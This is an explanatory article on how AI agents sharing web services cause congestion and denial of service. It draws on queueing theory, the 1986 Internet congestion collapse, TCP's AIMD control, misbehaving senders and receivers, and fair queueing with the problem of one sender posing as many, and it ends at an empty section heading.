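# Congestion and denial of service among AI agents that share services

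## How a shared service becomes overloaded

Congestion occurs when users ask a shared service for more work than it can promptly complete. Websites, search indexes, payment systems and the servers that run language models all become congested at times. Their users were once mostly people with browsers, along with programs that followed fixed instructions, such as the crawlers that collect pages for search engines. They now also include AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out their own steps toward a goal, today usually using a language model to choose the steps. An agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, such as a traveller who wants a cheap flight or a company that wants its software tested.

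Much of the web is an open ecosystem, which agents with many different owners can enter without a common authority admitting or directing them. A travel site may receive ten thousand agents with unrelated principals in an afternoon, and nobody can ask them all to take turns. If their combined requests exhaust one of the site's resources, users can no longer reach the site, which is a denial of service. This can happen without anyone intending harm, although people associate the term with attackers, especially in its "distributed" form, where the requests come from many sources at once.

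### Delay near capacity

A service's capacity is the most work it can complete per unit of time. Requests that arrive while it is busy wait in a queue. The simplest mathematical model of a queue has one server, which takes requests in order of arrival. The requests come at random moments, independently of one another, and the time each one needs also varies at random. The average time from a request's arrival to its completion is then

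mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

Suppose a server can complete 100 requests a second. When 50 arrive each second, the average request takes 20 milliseconds. At 90 a second it takes 100 milliseconds, and at 99 it takes one second. Increasing traffic by 10%, from 90 to 99 requests a second, therefore makes the average request take ten times as long.

Delay rises steeply near capacity because random arrivals come in clumps, and only spare capacity can clear them. Suppose 20 extra requests arrive together at a server that can handle 100 a second. At half load, the server can handle 50 more a second, so it clears the extra requests in under half a second. At 99 requests a second, it can handle only one more, so clearing them takes about 20 seconds. *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026), a short tutorial, says that raising load from 80% to 90% of capacity lengthens the queue by more than raising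 it from zero to 80% does. It advises staying below 80 to 85% wherever delay matters. Above capacity, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. With 110 arrivals a second, the backlog grows by ten every second, so after a minute 600 requests are waiting and a new one faces a delay of six seconds.

Real services differ from the model, mostly in ways that make congestion worse. Some requests use far more computing resources than others, and Google's *Handling Overload* reports that the company's engineers learned "the hard way" not to measure capacity in queries per second. Requests also often don't arrive independently. If many agents start work on the hour, their requests cluster far more than they would by chance, and delays rise well before the average load looks dangerous.

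A slow service begins to fail because most clients, the programs that send it requests, abandon a request after a set time called the timeout. When the median response time equals the timeout, half of all requests fail. Yanacek's *Using load shedding to avoid overload* describes how Amazon's engineers see servers in this state keep completing requests that clients have already abandoned, so that a server is fully occupied but much of its work is wasted. The useful measure is therefore goodput, the rate at which the server completes work that is still useful to the client.

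When a request to an overloaded server fails, many clients repeat it, which adds to the load. The repeats multiply when services call other services. If each of three layers makes up to three attempts, one request at the top can become 27 at the bottom. Engineers call it congestion collapse when a system is busy but its goodput, the rate at which it completes useful work, has fallen to a small fraction of capacity. They call an overload a metastable failure when the system's own reactions keep it going after the trigger has gone.

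### Limits, refusals and retries

The usual first defence is a rate limit, which caps how many requests one identity (an account, access key or network address) may make in a given time. Many services enforce the cap with a token bucket. In the example in errorlookup-site.pages.dev's *429 Too Many Requests*, each identity gains one token a second, up to a maximum of 60. Each request uses one token, and the server refuses requests when none remain. A client with 60 tokens can send 60 requests at once, but then only one a second. This limits the long-run average while allowing bursts, which are normal because opening a single web page can set off dozens of requests.

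The refusal is usually a standard reply numbered 429, "Too Many Requests". Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, defined it for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to request pages. The reply may state how long the client should wait before trying again. In their example, a site allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour, and the reply gives a wait of 3,600 seconds. They deliberately did not specify how a server identifies users or counts requests. They also warned that sending 429 replies consumes resources, so a server flooded with requests may do better to drop connections without replying.

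A rate limit caps the requests from each identity but not the total. With the token bucket described above, a thousand clients with full buckets can send 60,000 requests in the same second without exceeding their limits. A server that completes 100 requests a second needs ten minutes to process them. A speaker at a USENIX conference for reliability engineers concluded that per-user limits do not protect the service.

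If the refused clients all retry at once, they cause what *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022), guidance from Amazon Web Services, calls a retry storm. The standard remedy is backoff, in which the client waits longer after each failure, for instance one second, then two, then four. With backoff alone, though, a thousand clients that fail at the same instant will all retry one second later, and again two seconds after that. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait, which spreads out the retries.

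Backoff and jitter can do less than their wide recommendation suggests. Brooker, an AWS engineer who had done much to popularise jitter, wrote *What is Backoff For?* (2022) partly to correct this impression. Backoff helps in a short spike because it moves work to a quieter moment, but in a long overload the postponed work comes due while the service is still full. It then helps only if there are few clients and each finishes one request before starting the next, because delaying a retry also delays the client's next new request. In Brooker's simulation of a long overload with a very large number of clients, backoff had almost no effect on the extra traffic from retries. He adds that what matters is how many things work in parallel, so a single program that launches many calls at once can behave like an unlimited number of clients. Agents often make many calls at once.

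When clients do not reduce the load, the server has to do so through load shedding, which means refusing some requests early so that it can complete the rest. If 150 requests arrive each second at our server, it can refuse 50 immediately and answer the other 100 in time. If it accepts all 150, the queue grows until hardly any client gets an answer before the timeout. Yanacek describes refinements, such as discarding requests whose senders have already stopped waiting, or serving a person's page view ahead of a crawler's. Refusing requests also takes some of the server's capacity, so a large enough flood still reduces goodput.

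A circuit breaker is an automatic rule in the calling program that stops or slows calls to a service that shows signs of failing. It typically counts recent failures, blocks calls once the count passes a threshold, and after a pause lets a trial call through to check whether the service has recovered. AWS's *Retry with backoff pattern* recommends it for errors that will not clear soon, when more retries would be wasted.

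### Attack, fault or crowd

A server that can complete 100 requests a second becomes overloaded if it receives 200, whether from an attack, a fault or ordinary use. An attacker who controls 20,000 machines can produce that load by having each send one request every 100 seconds. A faulty agent might mistake a permanent error for a temporary one and repeat the same call 20 times a second, so ten copies of it would also send 200 requests a second. Ordinary use can produce the same load if 20,000 shoppers each ask an agent to watch a price and each agent checks the page every 100 seconds, a rate that any one of the shoppers would think modest.

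The looping agent stands out because a few sources send far too many requests. The attack and the shoppers may look the same, because each consists of 20,000 addresses sending one request every 100 seconds, and requests don't include their purpose. The server sees only the address, the page requested, the client software's description of itself, and sometimes a credential. An attacker can imitate most of these.

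Agents also weaken the clues that site owners used to rely on to identify scrapers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports measurements by DataDome, a company that sells protection against bots. In a sample of traffic from Muse, Meta's personal agent, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, because each Muse agent runs its browser on a virtual machine in the cloud. A request from someone's shopping assistant thus comes from the same kind of address as a scraper's. Sites can block the large AI companies' crawlers by their distinct names, but an agent that uses an ordinary browser need not send such a name.

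A service can also become overloaded without receiving more requests. According to Yanacek, this can happen when part of the service fails, or when clients switch from requests that take little work, such as those for cached pages, to requests that take much more. The right response depends on the cause. Adding capacity helps when many legitimate users arrive at once but wastes money during an attack, and a block that would stop an attacker also turns away legitimate users.

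### What agents change

People limit their own demand on a service because they read one page before opening the next, lose patience and sleep. By contrast, one question to a chatbot can set off visits to hundreds of websites, according to *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (Wheatley, 2026). A principal who wants faster results can start fifty copies of an agent as easily as one, and neither fatigue nor impatience stops the copies from retrying a page that fails to load. Agent traffic can still follow people's daily patterns. DataDome found that Muse's traffic over the day matched its users' activity more closely than it matched a scheduled crawl.

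Agents are also more alike than people are. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the agent requests in October 2026 on sites protected by HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection. Muse alone sent 59%. If one of these companies changes how its agent reacts to a slow page, a large share of agent traffic changes on the same day.

Shared client code has a similar effect, which can help or harm. According to a 2023 update to Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, most of AWS's client libraries now support exponential backoff and jitter, so programmers who use them no longer have to write their own. But tianpan.co (2026), a personal engineering blog, describes teams that wrap a crude retry loop around a model provider's library that already handles retries well, which brings the synchronised retries back. The same post points out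 that jitter on retries comes too late when a scheduler releases 500 jobs at the top of the minute, because their first attempts already collide.

### How much traffic comes from agents

No one measures bot traffic across the whole web. The published figures come from companies that mainly see their own customers' sites and sell products to people worried about bots. The meaning of "agent" also varies between counts.

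Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for a large share of websites, has by far the biggest sample. In June 2026 it attributed 57.4% of requests for web pages to bots. That figure includes every kind of bot, including old-fashioned crawlers, although Cloudflare's chief executive presented it as a milestone for agents and Wheatley reported it that way. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* gives a more telling figure from Cloudflare's review of 2025, when AI bots averaged 4.2% of page requests. The share has probably risen since. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), which announces tools for admitting agents and charging them, calls agents the fastest-growing part of automated traffic. The device-detection company 51Degrees, using a different sample, put AI bots at 13% of web traffic in September 2026, as Benjamin (2026) reported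 in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*.

Most AI bots are crawlers and scrapers. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, and two Meta crawlers made about half of them. Agents that operate a browser for a user sent 58.2 million in September, which is under 1% of an average month's total in that quarter. HUMAN Security (2026) announced that agent traffic rose by 7,851% in 2025, but the percentage is so large mainly because the starting point was small. In December, agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in the company's data, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Agent traffic has since kept growing from that larger base, and HUMAN's count for October 2026 was 2.6 times September's and about eight times August's.

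The most direct estimate of agents' share of all visitors is also the lowest. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) analysed 9.8 million visitors over 30 days to the sites of a few dozen customers and found that 0.2% were agents acting for a person, while 44% were other kinds of bot. The sample is small, but Packer sells agent detection and so had a commercial reason to find more agents. His figure includes only agents that run a full browser, and omits those that fetch pages without one or call a service's programming interface directly. Share of visitors is also a poor guide to load, because one agent can make hundreds of requests. About half of web traffic is automated, but most of that comes from older kinds of bot. Agents in the strict sense are still a very small share of traffic, though that share is multiplying within months.

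Engineers have dealt with overloaded networks since the 1980s, but it is unclear how much of what they learned applies to programs that belong to strangers and choose their own steps. A cap on each agent identity may protect very little if a single principal can spread demand over thousands of identities, or if many agents coordinate. An overload can also spread, because clients turned away from one service may try another, and a service that waits for a slow one becomes slow itself. Operators therefore also need to know how failures spread between services.

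## The Internet's congestion collapse of 1986 and the voluntary control that ended it

In October 1986, ordinary traffic brought parts of the Internet almost to a standstill, with no attacker involved. Van Jacobson of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory reported in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) that the data rate between the laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. It was the first of a series of such collapses. Jacobson and Michael Karels of the university devised a fix, which still depends on each sender slowing down voluntarily.

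### How copies crowd out new data

The Internet carries data in packets, which routers (then called gateways) pass from link to link. When packets arrive faster than the next link can take them, the router holds them in a queue, and it discards packets when the queue is full. Most programs rely on TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, to handle lost packets. The receiver acknowledges the data it gets, and the sender resends a packet if no acknowledgement arrives before a timer runs out.

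Two years before the collapse, Nagle (1984), in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, described how the retransmission timer could bring a network down, and named the problem "congestion collapse". Suppose a packet and its acknowledgement normally take one second to make the round trip, and the sender transmits a copy if no acknowledgement arrives within two. If a burst of traffic lengthens the queues until the round trip takes three seconds, the sender transmits a copy while the original is still waiting in a queue. The copies lengthen the queues further, so more timers run out and senders add more copies. If senders transmit every packet four times, three quarters of the network's work is wasted while every link is busy.

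TCP programs of the time waited longer after each retry, but only up to a maximum. Once the round trip took longer than that maximum, they kept sending copies of packets before acknowledgments could arrive. Nagle called this state stable because the copies keep the queues full and the full queues lead to more copies. He and his colleagues at Ford Aerospace, which ran a private network with links of very unequal speed, deliberately drove the network into this state, and it stayed there. Giving the routers more memory would have made the congestion worse. Routers with longer queues discard packets later, so the round trip can grow further and a larger share of the packets in the network are duplicates.

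Few others had seen the problem, because the main research network, the ARPANET, had spare capacity and could hold back the computers attached to it. Nagle had also seen how much damage a single sender could do. In late 1983, a bug made one ARPANET computer resend the same packet as fast as the network would accept it. The router at the edge of Ford's network repeatedly sent the standard message to slow down, but the computer ignored these messages for several hours until it crashed. During that time, hardly any useful traffic passed between the two networks.

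### Jacobson's repairs

By 1988, routers commonly discarded 10% of incoming packets, according to Jacobson and Karels (1988). They blamed implementations of TCP more than the protocol itself, because the obvious way to implement it led to exactly the wrong response to congestion.

The repair starts from a rule that Jacobson called conservation of packets. Each sender has a window, the number of packets it may have in transit at once. When the window is full, the sender transmits a new packet only after an acknowledgement shows that an old one has left the network. Acknowledgements return no faster than the slowest link on the path delivers packets, so a sender that waits for them matches the speed of that link without measuring it.

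A new connection has no acknowledgements to wait for, and the programs of 1986 began by sending a whole window of packets at once. A computer on a fast local network could send eight packets to a slow long-distance link at 200 times the link's speed. Jacobson's remedy, *slow start*, begins with a window of one packet and adds one for every acknowledgement. The window therefore doubles with each round trip and reaches 32 packets after five. In a test between two computers, the old program got 35% of the available bandwidth and sent some of the data five times, while the new one resent nothing.

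The timer needed a better estimate of how long to wait. The existing standard told senders to average recent round trips and wait about twice the average, which according to Jacobson worked only while the network was at most 30% full. Beyond that, delays vary too much. At 75% of capacity, round trips can differ by a factor of 16, and the timer runs out on packets that are merely late. His version also tracks how far each round trip strays from the average:

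timeout = average round trip + 2 × average deviation

If the average is 100 milliseconds and the typical deviation is 10, the sender waits 120 milliseconds. If the deviation rises to 80 and the average stays the same, it waits 260.

If a packet needs resending more than once, the sender backs off exponentially. Jacobson defended this with an argument from control theory. He conceded that even exponential backoff can't theoretically guarantee stability with an unlimited number of users, but wrote that real networks don't have unlimited users. Brooker's simulation of a long overload with a very large number of clients showed the same weakness in exponential backoff.

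The sender also has to discover how large a window the path can handle, which changes as other senders come and go. Jacobson used packet loss as the signal. On most paths, under 1% of packets were lost to damage in transit, so a loss almost always meant that a queue had overflowed. When a packet is lost, the sender halves its target window. Otherwise it adds one packet to the window per round trip to test for free capacity. Engineers call this additive increase, multiplicative decrease, or AIMD. The sender has to cut its window steeply because queues in a congested network grow exponentially, and it has to raise the window gently because a network is much easier to fill than to empty.

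Jacobson tested the combination with four pairs of computers sharing one link that could carry 25 kilobytes of data a second. With the old programs, about 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats. One connection got 8 kilobytes a second, two got 5, and one got half a kilobyte, while about a quarter of the link's capacity carried unneeded copies. With the new programs, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the connections used the whole link. Two of them got 8 kilobytes a second and two got 4.5, which Jacobson traced to older software at the receiving end.

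### Why the shares even out

Jacobson stated "without justification" that a small constant increase was the best policy. Chiu and Jain (1989) gave the argument for it in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*. They assumed that the network gives every sender the same one-bit signal, either "overloaded" or "not overloaded", and that no sender knows what the others are doing.

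Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 100 packets per round trip, and one sends 80 while the other sends 20. The link is full, so the next increase causes a loss. Both senders halve their rates, to 40 and 10, which shrinks the gap between them from 60 to 30. Each then adds one packet per round trip. After 25 round trips they reach 65 and 35, and the link is full again, with the gap still at 30. Each halving of the rates also halves the gap, and the equal increases that follow don't change it.

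| Each time the link fills | First sender | Second sender | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 0.74 |
| After one cycle | 65 | 35 | 0.92 |
| After two cycles | 57.5 | 42.5 | 0.98 |
| After three cycles | 53.75 | 46.25 | 0.99 |

The index in the last column is the one Chiu and Jain used. For *n* senders with rates *x*, it is

fairness = (sum of *x*)² / (*n* × sum of *x*²)

The fairness index equals 1 when all rates are equal and 1/*n* when one sender has everything. Multiplying every rate by the same number leaves the index unchanged, so if both senders doubled their rates instead of adding to them, 40 and 10 would become 80 and 20 again, and the second sender would never catch up. Subtracting a fixed amount after a loss also fails. If both senders subtracted ten packets and later added ten back, their rates would go from 80 and 20 to 70 and 10 and back again forever.

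The proof assumes that the senders react at the same time. Chiu and Jain warned that they could not guarantee convergence when the signal reaches some senders much later than others. In practice, connections with short round trips increase their windows more often and get more of the link. Floyd and Fall (1999) note in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* that a connection's throughput varies inversely with its round-trip time. AIMD also evens out shares between connections rather than people, so someone who opens nine connections against a neighbour's one can expect about nine tenths of the link.

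### Senders and receivers that cheat

Everything so far assumes that senders obey the rule, but nothing in the network of the 1980s and 1990s forced them to. Floyd and Fall simulated what happens when one sender doesn't. Three TCP connections shared a link with a stream that used UDP, a simpler protocol that leaves the sending rate to the application. As the stream sped up, the TCP connections lost packets and slowed down, and the stream took the capacity they gave up. Near the highest sending rate simulated, the stream left them almost no capacity.

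A second simulation produced a different kind of collapse. After the shared link, the UDP traffic entered a link with only 9% of the capacity, so the next router discarded most of the UDP packets after they had already used the shared link. With three such streams and one TCP connection, the shared link's goodput fell to 10% of its maximum. Making the router serve the four senders in turn raised it only to 35%, because three of every four turns still went to traffic that would mostly be discarded. Floyd and Fall concluded that a very large number of small senders without congestion control could threaten collapse regardless of the order in which the router served them. Unlike Nagle's collapse, this one ends when the load falls. An agent that requests a hundred pages and discards ninety of them unread wastes a site's capacity in much the same way, except that the agent discards the data instead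 of a router.

The receiver can cheat too. In *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver*, Savage, Cardwell and colleagues (1999) showed that a web browser could make an ordinary server send it data arbitrarily fast, using only messages that the TCP specification permits or that the server at least accepts. Since a sender in slow start adds a packet to its window for each acknowledgement, a receiver can acknowledge one packet in ten pieces and make the window grow ten times as fast. It can also acknowledge packets that haven't arrived yet, though it loses some of the data if one goes missing. The change took fewer than 75 lines of code in Linux, and Savage and colleagues reported that it worked against all the popular operating systems, although two of them resisted one trick each. With the change, most web pages loaded in two round trips.

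They also designed a fix in which the sender puts a random number in each packet and the receiver has to return the sum of the numbers it has received, so it can't acknowledge packets that never arrived. With that change, a receiver that sends false acknowledgments can only slow itself down. But someone who wants an unfair share of bandwidth has no reason to install it, so they suggested that servers give limited service to receivers without it.

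In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Akella, Seshan and colleagues examined whether the Internet would fail if everyone behaved this way. They modeled a game in which each sender sets its own increase and decrease to get the most throughput, and looked for the Nash equilibria, the states in which no sender can gain by changing its settings alone. With the TCP of the early 1990s and routers that simply discarded packets when full, the equilibria were reasonably efficient. That TCP recovered badly from losing several packets at once, so a greedy sender mostly reduced its own throughput. Newer versions recover better, so greedy senders lose less, and with these versions the equilibria were very inefficient. Akella and colleagues found that a lightweight mechanism in the routers could restore efficiency. It builds on CHOKe, in which the router compares each arriving packet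 with one picked at random from the queue and drops both if they belong to the same connection. Senders that fill the queue therefore lose packets most often, and the router doesn't have to keep records of individual senders.

### Why most senders complied

Savage and colleagues asked in their slides why everyone doesn't cheat, and answered in part that cheating takes both motive and opportunity. A web server's operator has the opportunity, since the server controls the sending, but wants to serve all visitors and gains little by flooding one. The visitor has the motive, but until their paper, people assumed that a computer that only receives data had no opportunity to cheat.

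Akella's result suggests another explanation, which is that for some years cheating brought no benefit. Floyd and Fall mention a third, the social pressure on software companies from engineers who agreed that congestion control was needed. They thought this pressure was too weak to rely on, because a user who ignored congestion control might well get more bandwidth.

The explanation that fits the evidence best is that TCP is part of the operating system, so a handful of organisations decided how nearly every computer would behave. Jacobson put his algorithms into the Berkeley version of Unix, and the standard for Internet hosts then made slow start and congestion avoidance compulsory, as the LBL Network Research Group records. Most users never knew there was a setting to change. Floyd and Fall observed in 1999 that all conforming versions of TCP had kept to the limits on increase and decrease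 since 1988. The receiver's tricks are a good test of this explanation because they were public, needed little code and benefited the user, and any Linux user could install them. Years later there was still no evidence that any TCP software was using them.

Application programmers showed less restraint than operating-system makers when the choice was theirs. Floyd and Fall wrote their paper because a growing number of programs used UDP without congestion control, and web browsers began opening several TCP connections at once. Standards and social pressure probably mattered, but they worked on a few operating-system makers who met in the same committees. The same pressure would probably not work on a million separate users.

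### What an agent has in place of a lost packet

Agents' requests mostly travel over TCP or newer protocols with similar controls, so more agents won't necessarily bring back the collapse of 1986. But TCP limits packets, not the work they cause. A search request may fit in one packet and keep a database busy for ten seconds. A thousand agents can overload the database while the network is nearly idle and drops no packets, so TCP doesn't slow them down.

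Agents have to take their congestion signal from the service. Packet loss was a good signal because every network already produced it, it nearly always meant congestion, and the operating system acted on it without asking the application. Agents have no signal as clear. A 429 reply usually means that one identity has used up its allowance, which can happen while the server is half idle. A slow answer may come from congestion or from a difficult query. A refusal may come from a bot filter, in which case waiting will not help. People misread such signals too. *On the Evolution of End-to-end Congestion Control in the Internet*, a set of slides from 1999, lists impatient users pressing "Reload" as the application-level counterpart of TCP's unnecessary retransmissions.

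Packet conservation is easier to apply to agents than the loss signal. An agent can limit how many requests it has in progress and start a new one only when an old one finishes, whatever the reason for the delay. It can also adjust that limit by AIMD, as engineers have done with calls to language-model servers. But this method can't reduce an agent's load below one request in progress. If 20,000 agents are each at that minimum, only longer waits between requests or fewer agents will reduce the load further. TCP has the same minimum at a window of one packet, where it relies on its retransmission timer.

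Someone also has to write these rules into the agents. For TCP, the maker of the operating system did this. For an agent, it may be the author of a client library, the company that runs the agent, the principal who writes its instructions, or the model itself, if it writes its own loop for fetching pages. Meta and OpenAI, which send most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security counts, could build the rules into much of today's agent traffic, as Berkeley Unix did for TCP. Until someone does, a client can ignore the wait specified in a 429 reply. In the terms of Savage and colleagues, an agent has the browser's motive, because its principal wants quick results, and the server's opportunity, because it decides how many requests to send.

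### Language models as senders

*CCA Reimagined* (Qin, Wang and Shangguan, 2026) tested a language model as the controller of the sending rate in a network simulator. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is far weaker than those now in use. It received recent figures for its window, round-trip time, throughput and resent packets, and replied with a new window, about once a second on a link of constant speed. Ordinary TCP still handled the start of each connection and its timeouts.

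The experiments on sharing put three senders on one link for two minutes, once at constant speed and three times with speeds recorded on mobile networks in New York. When the model controlled all three, they divided the link fairly evenly. At constant speed they used 26%, 36% and 37% of its capacity. Qin and colleagues write that the averages differ by less than 5%, but this understates the differences, since the senders got 42%, 27% and 29% on one of the mobile recordings. All three senders had the same instructions, which told the model to maintain fairness with other senders, so its sharing was prompted.

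Then one of the three senders switched to BBR, a conventional algorithm from Google that estimates the path's capacity and doesn't directly cut its window after a loss. BBR took between 48% and 66% of the capacity, and in one case a sender controlled by the model was left with 9%. An earlier version, in which the model had less control, also lost out to a standard AIMD algorithm. Qin and colleagues give no figures for BBR against two conventional senders, so it isn't clear how much of the result is specific to language models. Their explanation would apply to any cautious sender. The round trip lengthens and throughput drops both when a rival joins the link and when the link itself slows down. The model couldn't tell the two apart, so it sent less in both cases, and the rival took the capacity it gave up.

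Qin and colleagues then added a rule to the instructions, telling the model to "spike up like Bbr" when its throughput and window were low. BBR's share fell from 66% to 50% on one recording and from 48% to 38% on another, and the share of the sender that had received 9% rose to 20.5%. They present this as a trade-off between equal sharing and delay, but the average round trip rose only from 88.8 to 89.5 milliseconds on the first recording and hardly changed on the second. Adding the rule took two sentences of plain English, whereas the browser trick of 1999 had required changes to an operating system.

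## Fair queueing and the question of who gets a share

TCP's congestion control works only if senders agree to slow down. A router can also control whose packet goes next, so that a sender who won't slow down gains nothing. Nagle (1985), in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, proposed a way to do this ten months before the collapse of 1986.

### Congestion as a game

Nagle imagined a router with unlimited memory that still discards packets when their lifetime runs out, by default after 15 seconds. If packets arrive faster than the outgoing link can carry them, and the router sends them in order of arrival, the queue grows until every packet waits for almost its whole lifetime. The packets that do get out have one second left and expire at the next router, so the link is busy but no data reaches its destination.

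Serving packets in order of arrival also rewards the senders who cause congestion, since whoever sends the most gets the largest share. Each sender therefore gains by sending more, but when they all do, throughput falls for everyone. Nagle compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture each gain by adding animals until the grass is gone. He thought that agreements to behave well tend to break down as groups grow. He also doubted that an authority could order computers to behave, because good behaviour is hard to define from the outside. He preferred to change the rules so that each sender does best by doing what suits the whole network.

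Nagle already had automated users in mind. One of his examples was the automatic redialler, which Brazil had banned. It rapidly repeats failed telephone calls and so adds load to an overloaded system.

His new rule gives each source computer its own queue at the router. The router takes one packet from each queue in turn and skips empty queues. A computer that sends too much lengthens only its own queue, and if it sends far too much, its packets expire before they leave. A computer's best strategy is to keep exactly one packet waiting, because it then never misses a turn and its packets wait as little as possible. If the router runs out of memory, it drops the last packet in the longest queue.

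### Max-min fairness

Some senders want less than an equal share, so a fair rule has to determine who gets what they leave. *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (Demers, Keshav and Shenker, 1989) uses a standard called max-min fairness. An allocation meets this standard if no sender receives more than it asked for and the smallest amount any sender receives is as large as possible. The same must hold for the remaining senders after the sender with the smallest amount has taken its share.

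Suppose a link can carry 12 units, and three senders ask for 2, 4 and 10. Equal shares would be 4 each. The first sender needs only 2, which leaves 10 for the other two, or 5 each. The second needs only 4, so the third gets the remaining 6. Each sender gets its full request or 6 units, whichever is smaller.

A router that serves packets in order of arrival divides a full link's capacity in proportion to how much each sender transmits. The table compares the two rules and shows what happens if the third sender raises its demand from 10 to 34.

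| | First sender (wants 2) | Second sender (wants 4) | Third sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival, third wants 10 | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Order of arrival, third wants 34 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| Max-min, third wants 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Max-min, third wants 34 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

### Finish numbers

Nagle's rule doesn't quite achieve this, because packets differ in length. If one sender uses 1,000-bit packets and another uses 100-bit packets, taking one from each in turn gives the first sender ten times as much of the link. Ideally, the router would send one *bit* from each queue in turn, but routers have to send whole packets. Demers and colleagues solved this by having the router work out when each packet would have finished under the bit-by-bit scheme and send packets in that order.

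The router counts imaginary rounds, in each of which every busy queue sends one bit. When a packet arrives, the router computes

finish number = start number + packet length

The start number is the current round or the finish number of the sender's previous packet, whichever is larger. Whenever the link becomes free, the router sends the waiting packet with the lowest finish number.

Suppose Alice has two 1,000-bit packets waiting at round 0 and Bob has five 400-bit packets. Alice's finish numbers are 1,000 and 2,000, and Bob's are 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000. The router sends two of Bob's packets, one of Alice's, two more of Bob's, and then the last packet from each, so both have sent 2,000 bits. If Carol's single 200-bit packet arrives at round 850, its finish number is 1,050, so it goes out right after Alice's first packet. People who send little therefore get quick service even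 when others keep the link full. But Carol can't save up turns while she is idle, because her start number is never lower than the current round.

With this method, the amount each sender has transmitted never differs from the bit-by-bit ideal by more than one maximum-size packet.

### What enforcement adds

Demers and colleagues simulated a router shared by a file transfer, an interactive session, and a third source that had no congestion control and sent packets at twice the speed of the outgoing link. When the router served packets in order of arrival, the third source shut out the other two almost completely. With fair queueing, the file transfer and the interactive session got their fair shares. The third source got much less than its fair share because the router discarded many of its packets but still counted them toward that share.

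Fair queueing also gives senders a reason to use better congestion control. In another simulation, two senders used Jacobson's congestion control and two used the cruder control it replaced. When the router served packets in order of arrival, the cruder senders got more of the link, so anyone who adopted Jacobson's control lost capacity to those who hadn't. Under fair queueing, the senders using Jacobson's control got more.

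Senders still have to slow down under fair queueing. When six file transfers using the old flow control overloaded a fair-queueing router, they kept overfilling their own queues and resending lost packets, and useful throughput stayed 12% below the optimum. Demers and colleagues concluded that a network needs both fair queues and senders that adjust their rates sensibly.

A website could likewise keep a queue for each client and serve the clients in turn. Unlike a rate limit, this wouldn't hold a client back while the server has spare capacity. But it wouldn't help when no single client asks for too much. If 20,000 shopping agents with modest demands together ask for twice what the server can complete, each agent gets half of what it asked for when they take equal turns, and the queues keep growing.

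### The cost of telling senders apart

A fair router needs a queue and a running finish number for every active sender, and it has to find the lowest number each time it sends a packet. Demers and colleagues didn't know whether anyone could build such a router fast enough for optical fibre. Hardware has improved since, but Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2024), in *Principles for Internet Congestion Management*, estimated that an Internet-wide scheme with a queue for every paying customer would need millions of queues. A router maker had told them it would soon offer nearly half a million queues.

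Some large networks still don't use fair queueing. *Characterizing the Configuration of Starlink Queuing* (2026) describes a test of the satellite network in which ten connections used Cubic, a common version of TCP, and ten more started 30 seconds later with BBR. The connections didn't get equal shares of the capacity, which suggests that Starlink has no fair queueing between them. Memory is probably a smaller obstacle to fair queueing in a web service than in a router, because a web service handles far fewer requests than a router handles packets.

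Deciding what counts as one sender is harder. Demers and colleagues considered four answers and found a flaw in each. With one share per source computer, a file server that works for hundreds of people gets no more than a single user's machine. With one share per receiver, a malicious sender can use up a victim's share by sending the victim junk. With one share per program, people start more programs to get more shares. With one share per pair of source and destination, a malicious source can take almost everything by sending to many destinations, although it gets no useful work done. They chose pairs as the best compromise. They also showed how to give some pairs a larger share than others, but called "the politics of assigning the priorities" the truly vexing problem.

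### One sender poses as eleven

Suppose ten busy senders share a fair router, and each gets 10% of the link. One of them then poses as eleven. The router now sees 20 queues and gives each 5%, so the sender with eleven queues takes 55%, and the nine honest senders fall from 10% to 5%. With *k* identities against nine honest senders, the share is

share = *k* / (*k* + 9)

It takes 81 identities to reach 90% and 891 to reach 99%. The router follows its rule perfectly throughout.

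In 1985, Nagle wrote that a malicious computer could get a larger share by using many source addresses, but he called this an attack that was "not likely to happen by accident" and left it to security specialists. Agents can cause the same problem by accident, because a principal might start fifty copies of an agent just to finish sooner. If each copy runs on its own machine in the cloud, a server that keeps one queue per address will treat them as fifty senders.

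Traffic doesn't show how many people are behind it. *Contracts* (2025), a paper on how competing connections settle on their shares, points out that if one connection exactly imitates the combined effect of three, a competitor can't tell the difference, although the competitor's fair share is half the link in one case and a quarter in the other. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that, in practice, a system can't rule out false identities without a central authority to vouch for the real ones. The network researcher Sergey Gorinsky concluded that fairness should apply to the humans behind the traffic, and that this would require a very different network. Wroclawski (2007) quoted him in *why fair sharing?*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, and recommended a new paper that made the same complaint at length.

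### Briscoe's case against equal rates

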